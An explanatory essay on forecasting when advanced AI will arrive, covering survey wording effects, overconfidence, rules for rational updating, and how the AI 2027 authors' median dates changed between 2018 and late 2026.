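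The gap between forecasts for tasks (HLMI) and for occupations (full automation) is several times the gap between formats, and it appears whether respondents give dates or probabilities. In 2023, the median date given for a 50% chance of arrival was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for full automation. The median probability given for arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

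Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. One possible explanation they list is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference in wording is unlikely to explain much of the gap. By the early 2050s, the published curves give a little over 50% for HLMI and about 20% for full automation. If fear of disruption were the only cause, respondents would have to think that a disruption had about a 60% chance of blocking automation by then.

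The survey provides some evidence against another possible explanation, that people think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". It also asked respondents to name a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over, and the most common category was computer and mathematical work, followed by science. If respondents had expected manual work to delay full automation, more of them should have named a manual job.

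The order of the questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, then named a job they thought would be hard to automate. The HLMI group did none of this. Thinking of a specific difficult job could easily make the automation of "all occupations" seem further off.

Respondents may also have overlooked the instruction to ignore adoption. That mistake is easy to make. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, describe the full-automation estimate as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability, which the question explicitly rules out. (Language models did most of the drafting of that report, with human researchers checking the facts.)

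Adamczewski proposes pooling the two questions, which gives a 50% date of 2073. The argument for pooling is that readers will remember only one number and will otherwise choose the one they like. Of seven papers that cited either 2023 result, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the later one. But 2073 is a compromise between two groups whose answers were decades apart, and it hides the comparison's most important finding, that researchers' views on the subject are unstable. Quoting both dates shows the gap and takes only a few more words.

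### Overconfidence in interval forecasts

Psychologists have studied the same choice of format with questions that have known answers. They usually ask for a low and a high estimate that should contain the truth 80% or 90% of the time, then count how often it falls between them. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reported that 90% intervals typically contain the right answer less than half the time. Experience in a field doesn't reliably fix this. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013), senior finance executives gave 80% intervals for stock-market returns, and the actual return fell inside them only 36% of the time.

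Interval estimates are overconfident mainly because the intervals are too narrow. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that some were only 40% as wide as they needed to be, and that the size of the error depended heavily on how the researchers asked for the interval.

Asking for probabilities reduces overconfidence. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a quantity lay within a given interval instead of producing an interval themselves. *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) divided the whole range of possible answers into bins and asked people for the probability of each. This reduced overconfidence considerably, and people who had done it once gave better ordinary intervals afterwards.

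These results are moderate evidence for using the probability format for AI timelines. The experiments used quantities that the researchers could check, such as historical dates, but nobody can yet check most long-range AI forecasts. Also, a format that gives better range widths doesn't necessarily give a better median.

### Why the two formats disagree

Overconfidence alone can't explain the HLMI results. If the date group had the same median as the probability group but gave intervals that were too narrow, its 10% date would be too late and its 90% date too early. But its 10% date was 5 years away, earlier than the probability group's, which was 10 years away.

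Anchoring on the years in the question would also shift answers in the wrong direction. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) showed that people's probabilities drift toward an even split among the categories a question lists. The HLMI question divides the future into four periods: the first 10 years, the next 10, the 20 after that, and everything later (including never). An even split would give 25%, 50% and 75% by years 10, 20 and 40. The median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%, so this bias would have raised them and made HLMI look closer. Other kinds of anchoring are possible, and testing for them would require giving different groups different sets of years.

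A better explanation for the gap at 50% is that some people answer with the year they think most likely instead of the median. The probability group put a 10% chance on the first decade, 20% on the second and 20% on the next two combined, so the most likely time is 10 to 20 years away. A respondent with those beliefs who answered this way would say about 15 years instead of 40, which is more than enough to explain the gap. This doesn't explain the gap at 10%, because people wouldn't confuse a 10% date with their best guess.

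All three answers are consistent with people neglecting the tail. Someone asked for a date naturally imagines when the milestone will arrive, and so leaves out the futures in which it takes a century or never happens. Asking for the chance of arrival within 40 years also makes people decide how much probability to leave for later. The table is based on the curve implied by the probability group's median answers, with the latest 40% of outcomes removed.

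| Chance of arrival | Probability group's curve | Same curve without the latest 40% | Date group's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | About 6 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 40 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 90% | Well beyond 40 years | 44 years or later | 50 years |

The 40% share was chosen to match the middle row, so only the outer rows test the explanation, and they come out close. This is only a calculation on group medians, and none of these surveys tested the explanation directly. A survey could test it by first asking one date group for the chance that the milestone never arrives or takes more than a century. If tail neglect is the cause, that group should give later dates.

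### What to ask about a quoted median

A reader first needs to know whether the forecaster gave a date or a probability, and press reports are an unreliable source for this. Portfolio describes respondents to the December 2024 survey as estimating the year in which HLMI would become 50% likely. In the 2023 survey, only half the respondents answered a question like that. If AI Impacts combined the two formats in the same way again, and the answers differed in the same proportion as in 2023, the 2042 figure is a blend of about 2037 from one group and about 2050 from the other. Sarma and colleagues estimate the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years, which is similar to this gap.

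A reader should also ask how the forecaster handled the possibility of "never", whether the quoted date is a typical person's answer or a point on a curve averaged across respondents, and which questions came just before. If a survey used several wordings, the dates from the other wordings matter as much as the headline date.

Short-horizon forecasts need the same scrutiny, and asking the same people a second question sometimes makes it possible. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about eight-hour software tasks, and the median expert expected AI to manage them at an 80% success rate by 2030. It also asked what length of task AI could do at that success rate by the end of 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours in April. These answers imply slightly more than one doubling in about eight months, then slightly more than one doubling in the next three or four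 years. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours and 2028, imply a much milder slowdown.

An expert could expect progress to slow down that much. But the expert may also have reached the two answers in different ways, basing the short-range number on the recent trend and the date on a general sense of caution. Researchers can find out by showing the experts both answers together and asking which one they would change.

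## How far a forecast should move as time passes and evidence arrives

A forecaster who answers the same question a year later will usually give a different date. Part of the change comes from a year passing without the milestone, which rules out the earliest part of the old forecast. The rest comes from news, such as a surprising test result or a chip shortage. Readers can use the old forecast to calculate how much the passing year alone should move the median later, and only the rest of the change reflects what the forecaster has learned about AI.

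### Waiting

Let F(t) be the original forecast's probability that the milestone arrives within t years. If it hasn't arrived by then, the forecaster removes that part of the distribution and rescales the remaining 1 − F(t) to total 100%. The new median splits this remainder in half, so it is the date at which the original cumulative curve reaches F(t) + (1 − F(t))/2 = (1 + F(t))/2.

The invented forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival in 2027 and has its median at the end of 2030. If 2027 passes without arrival, the new median is the date at which the original cumulative probability reaches 55%, around September 2031. If 2028 also passes without arrival, the threshold rises to 64% and the median moves to about September 2033.

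The next table does the same for the lognormal example, with its median of 4 years and spread of 1.1.

| Years waited without arrival | Original chance of arrival by then | New median, in years from the original forecast | Wait still to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 10% | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 26% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 40% | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 50% | 8.4 | 4.4 |

The first year of waiting moves the median 0.6 years later. Every year after that moves it by more than a year, so the remaining wait gets longer. A forecaster who started with this view in January 2027 and updated it each January would give medians of January 2031, August 2031, October 2032, February 2034 and May 2035. Each revision follows correctly from the fact that the event has not happened yet, with no other new information, though to an onlooker the forecaster seems to keep postponing a failed prediction.

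How fast the median date moves as years pass without AGI depends on the shape of the forecast's distribution. An exponential forecast has a constant chance of arrival, so the median wait stays the same and the median date moves one year later for every year that passes. A heavier tail can make it move faster. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a model that treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, however AGI is defined. The user chooses a probability for the first year of AI research and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100 and one virtual success, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(100 + n). After 70 failed years that is 1 in 170, and the median wait is 169 years. Each further failure adds a year to that wait, so the median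 date moves two years later for every year that passes. The wait grows because each failure suggests that the yearly chance is lower than the forecaster thought.

A confident forecast hardly slips at first. If the spread were 0.3 instead of 1.1, two years without arrival would move the median by less than a week, and three years would move it by about three months. If a forecaster with that narrow a spread pushes the date back by a year within the first two years, the passage of time alone can't explain the change.

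A median that moves later as time passes therefore doesn't by itself show that the forecaster made an error. But a long enough wait does count against the lognormal forecast, which gives only a 26% chance of no arrival within 8 years and a 10% chance of no arrival within 16.

The waiting calculation also gives a baseline for measuring the effect of news. Suppose the forecaster who named January 2031 names the same month again a year later. Waiting alone should have moved the forecast to August 2031, so the year's news must have moved it earlier by about seven months. Waiting can only move a median later, so it can't account for the record of the AI Futures Project, whose dates have moved in both directions.

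This baseline assumes that as time passes, the forecaster learns only that the event hasn't happened yet. That is nearly true for an event that could happen without warning. But AI forecasters can also see how capable current systems are, which probably matters more than the fact that another year has passed.

### Why a fixed-date probability has no expected drift

News can move a forecast either way, but the rules of probability limit what a forecaster can expect it to do. Let A be the event that the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, and suppose that next year's evidence will take one of several forms, E₁, E₂ and so on. By the law of total expectation, an overall average equals the average of the averages within each case, weighted by how likely each case is. For the probability of A this gives

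P(A) = P(E₁) × P(A | E₁) + P(E₂) × P(A | E₂) + …

The left side is today's forecast. Each P(A | E) on the right is the forecast a coherent forecaster will give after seeing that evidence. So today's probability is the average of next year's possible probabilities. Someone at 30% who expects to average 40% next year has a reason to say 40% now. Many people in AI safety know this rule by the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

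This rule concerns the average change, so a forecaster may still be almost certain of the direction. The lognormal forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival within four years. After one year, there is a 10% chance that the milestone has arrived, which raises the probability to 100%, and a 90% chance that it hasn't, which lowers the probability to 44%. Weighted by their chances, these two outcomes still average 50%. Abram Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, described the opposite case, a person who is nearly sure of a universal law. Every day without a counterexample should make that person slightly surer, and these small, likely rises balance the unlikely but large fall if a counterexample appears.

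In a remark about the forecasting site Metaculus, Yudkowsky also suggested that a good reasoner's beliefs should follow "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". Lewis (2023) quotes the remark in *Rational predictions often update predictably* and disagrees with it. Forecasters on such sites regularly lower their probabilities a little as a deadline approaches, which is correct for an event that could happen at any time.

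Lewis argues that the same thing happens without a deadline effect. In January 2022, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Anyone who thinks Macron is the favorite should also think that the next piece of evidence will probably be good for him. In Lewis's illustration, good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, which averages out to 60% if good news is twice as likely as bad. Several small rises in a row would then be normal, but a forecaster who jumped straight to 90% in anticipation of them would be overconfident.

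### Median dates can drift

The rule doesn't cover medians, because the median of a mixture isn't the average of its components' medians. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI research is equally likely to be on a fast path, with a constant chance of success and a median wait of 2 years, or on a slow path, with a median wait of 20 years. An experiment next month will show which path it is on.

| | Today | If fast | If slow | Average after the experiment |
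|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 49% | 82% | 16% | 49% |
| Median wait | 5.2 years | 2 years | 20 years | 11 years |

On average, the forecaster can expect the probability to stay the same but the median to more than double. The forecaster still should not adopt 11 years as today's median, because the chance of arrival within 11 years is well above 50%. In other cases, the median can be expected to fall. If arrival were certain to come in either exactly 2 years (40%) or exactly 10 years (60%), today's median would be 10 years and the average later median would be 6.8 years.

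The mean date does follow the rule, if the mean exists. In the lognormal example it starts at 7.3 years. It rises to 8.1 after a year without arrival, but there was a 10% chance of arrival during that year, so the average across both outcomes is still 7.3. Lewis expects a different pattern when evidence arrives about a skewed forecast, with the mean usually moving slightly toward the most likely outcome and occasionally jumping far into the tail. For AI dates, that would mean small moves earlier and rare large moves later. Both patterns are coherent. The first appears when the forecaster learns mostly from time passing without arrival, and the second when the forecaster learns mostly about the technology.

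Changes in a median are therefore poor evidence of whether someone reasons well. Forecasters who want readers to be able to check their reasoning should publish a probability for at least one fixed date, and report it for that same date each time they update their forecast.

### How much movement to expect

A forecaster could satisfy the no-drift rule on average and still change their mind far too much or too little. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a test for this. The test adds up the squares of every change in the forecaster's probability for an event, including the final change to 100% or 0% once the outcome is known. For a forecaster who starts at p and updates correctly, the expected total is p(1 − p), whatever kind of evidence arrives and however often.

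If p is today's probability and q is the next one, then q equals p on average, so the expected squared movement, (q − p)², is the expected value of q² minus p². If p(1 − p) measures uncertainty, the expected fall in uncertainty is the same amount. Squared movement and lost uncertainty therefore match on average at every step, and no uncertainty remains at the end.

The expected total for a 40% forecast is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Suppose one piece of evidence will move the forecast to 60% or 20%, with equal probability, before the outcome is known.

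| History | Chance of this history | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% → 60% → 100% | 30% | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 |
| 40% → 60% → 0% | 20% | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 |
| 40% → 20% → 100% | 10% | 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 |
| 40% → 20% → 0% | 40% | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 |

The average of the four totals, weighted by probability, is 0.24. No single history has that total, and the most likely one has a third of it.

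Other correct histories are further from the average. If a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving within four years, and the same chance of arriving each month until it does, a forecaster who revises monthly has a 60% chance of lowering the probability from 40% to zero in steps of about one percentage point or less. The squares of those steps add up to about 0.003, less than a seventieth of the expected total, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. A single history therefore can never prove that someone moved too little.

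A single forecast history can show too much movement, but only in extreme cases. For someone who starts at 40%, the squared changes should total 0.24 on average. Totals can't be negative, so a total of 4.8 or more can have at most a 5% chance. A tighter bound from Augenblick and Rabin lowers that cutoff to about 2.6, which would still take 66 changes of 20 points each. Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that one-point changes in most weeks can be perfectly rational, which is consistent with this test. A one-point change has a square of 0.0001, so this person could make one every week for 46 years before the total reached 0.24.

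A firmer verdict requires pooling many forecasts. In a 2019 version of the article, Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who gave each piece of evidence 85% of its proper weight. The test caught the error 13% of the time with 10 forecast histories, 25% with 30, and 63% with 100. The test can be used before every outcome is known, because movement should also match the fall in uncertainty, on average, between any two earlier dates. That helps with AI milestones, most of which are still unresolved. But the histories have to be reasonably independent, and forecasts about AI tend to react to the same news.

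The test also requires probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a person reports only an expected value, such as an average arrival date, any sequence of reports could come from correct updating. Even an average date that swings between 2030 and 2040 every month could be reasonable for someone who sees a tiny chance that arrival is thousands of years away. We can't rule that out without knowing how uncertain the person was.

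In the same 2019 version, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half, so the excess movement looks like a personal habit. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain it.

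This seems to conflict with the view that forecasters generally update too slowly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a way to reconcile the two. It reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will move their forecasts too much in response to weekly product launches and too little in response to a rare result that should change their minds.

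### Steady drift and under-reaction

Many people have become more worried about AI after seeing that a new model was better than the last. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asked whether it can be rational to react this way repeatedly. It can if the improvement was a surprise, but people who already expected AI to improve should have taken that into account beforehand. Carlsmith was writing about the probability of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals, but the same argument applies to the probability that AI reaches a milestone by a given date.

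The main example is Carlsmith's own 2021 report, which gave a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% if that AI arrived. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than that when actually facing such systems, and soon more than doubled the 5%. Carlsmith's explanation is that abstract beliefs about the future don't feel real until something concrete appears, so people fail to use what they already know.

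Forecasters can check whether their probabilities are consistent by imagining the evidence before it arrives. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of full automation of coding by the end of 2030. They also think there is a 70% chance that AI will reliably complete week-long software projects next year. If it does, they would raise their forecast to 40%, and if it doesn't, they would lower it to 10%. Today's forecast should equal the probability-weighted average of those two later forecasts, which is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%, so at least one of the four numbers has to change. It need not be the 20%, because people can expect their future estimates to be mistaken. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a fear of flying, who will feel that a crash is more likely once on board but shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance.

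A coherent forecaster can give at most a 1/x chance that their probability will ever grow x-fold, because a bigger chance would imply a higher probability today. Someone who gives 5% to arrival by 2030 can give at most a 25% chance that they will ever raise that forecast to 20%. A reply to the essay applied the same reasoning to people who waver between 20% and 30%. Each rise has at most a 2/3 chance and each fall at most a 7/8 chance, so ten round trips in a row have at most about a 0.5% chance.

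Within those limits, Carlsmith allows that people can predict they will probably become more worried. If a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill, the passengers' risk of death is 8%. Suppose there will be a sign one mile on only if there is no waterfall. The passengers will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, though they will still expect to survive. They can't consistently predict an 80% chance of raising it to 50%. One of the replies applied the idea to AI progress: a person who expects AI to stall at some point, but isn't sure, should become a little more confident of AGI every year that it doesn't stall. The passing of time raises the probability in this case, but lowers it in the lognormal example.

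A more serious objection, from another reply, is that people who are learning correctly about something that changes slowly can look sluggish for years. In *Learning about the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) studied professional forecasts of interest rates and US government forecasts of economic growth. The errors in such forecasts run in the same direction for long periods and can be predicted from past revisions, as they would be if forecasters under-reacted. Farmer and colleagues showed that forecasters who follow the rules of probability perfectly, but don't know how the economy works, can produce the same patterns. In a 2022 talk on this work, they quoted an earlier economist's explanation that a statistical relationship can be plain in hindsight and very hard to find at the time.

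This could happen with AI. Say a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that progress has permanently sped up. Each month brings one piece of weak evidence, which points to a speed-up 60% of the time if there is one and 40% of the time if there isn't. If progress has sped up, a forecaster who updates correctly will typically be at about 36% after 10 months, 56% after 20 and 74% after 30. The climb is slow because each month's evidence is weak, though it can look like a refusal to accept the obvious. The expected change from the forecaster's starting point is still zero, because in the other 80% of cases there was no speed-up and the probability falls toward zero.

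One reply to Carlsmith recalled a real case of evidence that looks clearer now than it did at the time. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would have cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so some people concluded that the trend would soon break and that progress would stall unless AGI came first. The doubling time turned out to be more like 6 to 10 months, which left room for the trend to continue. Those people had been following AI's growth and had a reasonable argument that it favored later dates.

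Forecasts on many unrelated questions can be used to tell honest learning from under-reaction. Some starting points will be too high and others too low, so the drifts should cancel unless forecasters respond too slowly. Suppose news justifies a jump from 20% to 60%, but a forecaster closes only half of the remaining gap each quarter, going to 40%, then 50%, then 55%. Each revision then predicts another in the same direction. If this keeps happening across many questions, and rare large reversals don't make up for it, the forecaster is under-reacting. Lewis also suggests checking calibration. If events that a forecaster calls 80% likely happen far more often than that, and the mismatch grows with each successive revision, the forecaster is probably updating too slowly. The movement test is less useful for detecting a steady drift caused by a bad starting point. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations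 of people who started at 60% when 50% was right, it detected the drift in 6% of samples of 100 histories, about the rate of false alarms, whereas averaging the changes detected it in 52%.

AI timelines offer very few unrelated questions on which to judge forecasters. If fifty forecasters all moved their dates earlier over the same three years, they may all have updated too slowly, or they may all have started with the same reasonable doubt about one trend that happened to continue. Their fifty records are therefore closer to one observation than to fifty. The drift is still some evidence of under-reaction, since slow updaters produce it more often than good ones do, but it is weak evidence about any one forecaster.

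A forecaster who concludes that an old number was wrong shouldn't spread the correction over several years to make the record look smoother. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to the new number at once, even though the earlier forecast implied that so large a move was unlikely.

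## How the AI 2027 forecasts changed, and what revisions say about credibility

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Critics took the 2025 changes as a retreat, and at least one sympathetic reader complained that the 2026 changes came too late. The group explained most of the changes, so readers can estimate how much of each came from news about AI, from fixes to a faulty model, and from a change in what the group was forecasting.

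### Why the scenario kept its year

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of 2027 for AGI when the team began its first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Co-author Scott Alexander disclosed the change in the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because moving every event in a finished story would have been inconvenient.

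When AI 2027 was published, its lead author, Kokotajlo, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at roughly 40%, so even he thought it probably wouldn't arrive by then. Alexander's "80th percentile" label for the story implies a chance of only about 20%. The two numbers are compatible because Alexander was allowing for colleagues who expected slower progress, and because the story includes superintelligence by early 2028 as well as AGI in 2027.

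The people who built the published models expected later dates than the models produced. The task-length model had a median of August 2027 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030. Lifland had allowed for the model being wrong or incomplete, and other rough methods gave later dates.

### Both authors' medians from 2018 to January 2026

The AI Futures Project has collected Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI as far back as it could find them. "AGI" in the table means roughly TED-AI unless an entry names something else. The earliest figures were reconstructed from probabilities Kokotajlo gave for 2040.

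| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason given for the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (from 30% by 2040 for human–machine parity) | – | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (from 40% by 2040 for HLMI) | – | None |
| November 2020 | 2030 (for a "point of no return") | – | None; the milestone changed |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 (for transformative AI) | None |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on two AI tests |
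| December 2022 | 2027 | – | None; Kokotajlo was working at OpenAI |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland: partly the company of people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early runs of the timelines model, and high scores on a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | 2028 (for the intelligence explosion) | 2031 | Both: the models published with *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo: also a slowdown in pretraining |
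| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: model corrections, and evidence that AI slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo: a conversation with another forecaster |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in the scenario. Lifland: first results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, plus adjustments by hand |

Work on the *AI 2027* models led two authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, to revise their forecasts in opposite directions. Lifland moved his earlier because the models gave earlier dates than expected. Kokotajlo moved his later after hearing the argument behind one of the models, that AI would still face a series of gaps after mastering a research test. Their medians were eight years apart in mid-2024 and three years apart at publication. These revisions suggest that the models did more than restate what their builders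 already believed.

Some of the other reasons are weak. Lifland can't remember exactly why the median fell from 2050 to 2038, and attributes the next three-year drop partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 Lifland had been correcting for this influence, on the theory that people who work on AI safety lean toward early dates. Their opinions can be evidence if they know something relevant, but Lifland doesn't say that they did. Lifland does deserve credit for disclosing the influence.

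The table also shows that Kokotajlo's median was almost ten years away in November 2020, two and a half in January 2025 and five in January 2026. His forecasts therefore don't fit the common jibe that AGI is always the same number of years away.

### Model corrections in 2025

Kokotajlo's median moved about 2.4 years later in the nine months after publication. Nine months passing without AGI would explain at most five months of that shift, based on the earlier lognormal curve with a median of a little over three years. Something else must explain the rest, and for Lifland a good part of it was error in the model.

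The best-known technical criticism came in June 2025 from a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, who objected, among other things, to the version of the task-length model in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an infinite number of doublings takes 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months, so the curve reaches tasks of unlimited length in under four years, whatever task length it starts from.

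The forecast should depend a lot on how capable AI is today. Suppose a superhuman coder is 15 doublings away. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, making today's AI a thousand times worse (ten more doublings) would delay the milestone by 45 months. If each doubling takes less time than the last, as the model assumes, the same change would delay it by only 6 months, from 36 to 42. A forecast from this model therefore depends much more on the assumed shrinkage than on any measurement of current AI. titotal objected to the group presenting a rough model as rigorous research, not to rough models as such.

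Lifland replied for the team, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. The team defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long, has no finite limit on task length, so the trend must bend upward at some point. This is a good argument for a bend, but it doesn't show that the bend had started by 2025 or that 10% is the right rate. Those two assumptions produced the early dates.

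Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 that July for two reasons. One was the corrections, and the other was "downlift", which refers to a METR trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they used AI. A year later, Lifland and colleagues included the disagreement over how sharply the trend bends among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from task length. Another was that nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would. Lifland also wrote that the old model's date for a superhuman coder, December 2028, now looked worse than Lifland's personal median of 2030.

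In December 2025 the group replaced both old models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old models had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding. The same assumption caused problems again in November 2026.

### What the newspapers measured

In January 2026, the press presented the new model as a postponement of the apocalypse. Outlets in other countries picked up a *Guardian* report. Antena 3's Romanian version, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, has a headline that begins "The end is coming later". According to this coverage, Kokotajlo's team had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. Antena 3 mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely"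 estimate. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) gave the same dates but said only that the scenario had been one possibility.

The AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the old modal year with a single run of the new model at median inputs. It said they had also presented that run as Kokotajlo's view, although the website used Lifland's inputs by default and disclosed this in a note. It also objected that the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror* and *Inc.* had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new modal year, and it changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

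The reported delay for coding is from 2027 to December 2031, the model's date. The next table splits this delay into steps. In it, "2027" and "2028" mean the middle of those years, as in the group's own charts.

| What changed | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic: from the modal year to Kokotajlo's April 2025 median | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | +1.0 |
| Opinion: Kokotajlo's AGI median, April 2025 to January 2026 | Mid-2028 | December 2030 | +2.4 |
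| Milestone: from AGI to full automation of coding | December 2030 | Late 2029 | −1.1 |
| Person and method: from Kokotajlo's forecast to a model run with Lifland's inputs | Late 2029 | December 2031 | +2.1 |
| Total | Mid-2027 | December 2031 | +4.4 |

Only the second row is a change of mind, and it makes up a little over half of the total. Taking the steps in another order would shift some months between rows. The newspapers were right that the authors had moved later. Lifland's AGI median moved about three and a half years, even more than Kokotajlo's. But Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029, while a reader of these stories would have thought that Kokotajlo had once expected it in 2027 and now expected it in the early 2030s.

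The 2034 date for superintelligence has a similar problem. Lifland's median for TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts, was January 2035. Superintelligence is a more demanding milestone, so its median can't consistently be earlier, and 2034 wasn't Lifland's final forecast either.

### Three revisions in 2026

The press was still describing a delay when the forecasts turned around.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main kind of change |
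|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | AC | Late 2029 → mid-2028 | Early 2032 → mid-2030 | New evidence, one lowered threshold |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | The same |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 | New method, new condition |
| November 2026 | SAR | During 2027 | During 2027 | New evidence |

The November update also gave a range of 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028. This table has no April entry for SAR, so it can't be used to measure how far the SAR medians moved between April and August. Lifland and colleagues described their August forecasts as slightly earlier than before. In a November comment that Zvi quotes, Lifland gave the earlier SAR median as about 2030.

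In April, the AI Futures Project added three newly tested models to its data and switched to a revised version of METR's task-length measurements. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also required an Automated Coder to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but cut this to one year after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. That removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 doublings, which is roughly six months at the new rate. Kokotajlo's median moved by a little under a year and a half, so perhaps a third of the move came from this change. The one-year requirement may be right, but it is an opinion about what automation requires, and the measurements don't settle it.

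The August update shifted most of the weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The group's simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20x. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

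Current uplift was hard to estimate. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, which gives spring 2030 in the same formula. Anthropic's staff had reported 4x in an internal survey in April, which gives September 2027.

Kokotajlo found it striking that uplift, task length and company revenue all led to about the same date, and became more confident as a result. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters admitted in a note in the same post that they might have subconsciously chosen inputs to confirm their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before setting the uplift inputs.

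In August the group added the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which could also have moved some dates. An author who had been allowing for regulation or war would now give an earlier date without having changed their mind about the technology. The group didn't publish a separate figure for this effect.

### How the METR report moved the forecasts

The third revision was the fastest, with Lifland's SAR median moving about three years in less than three months. The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

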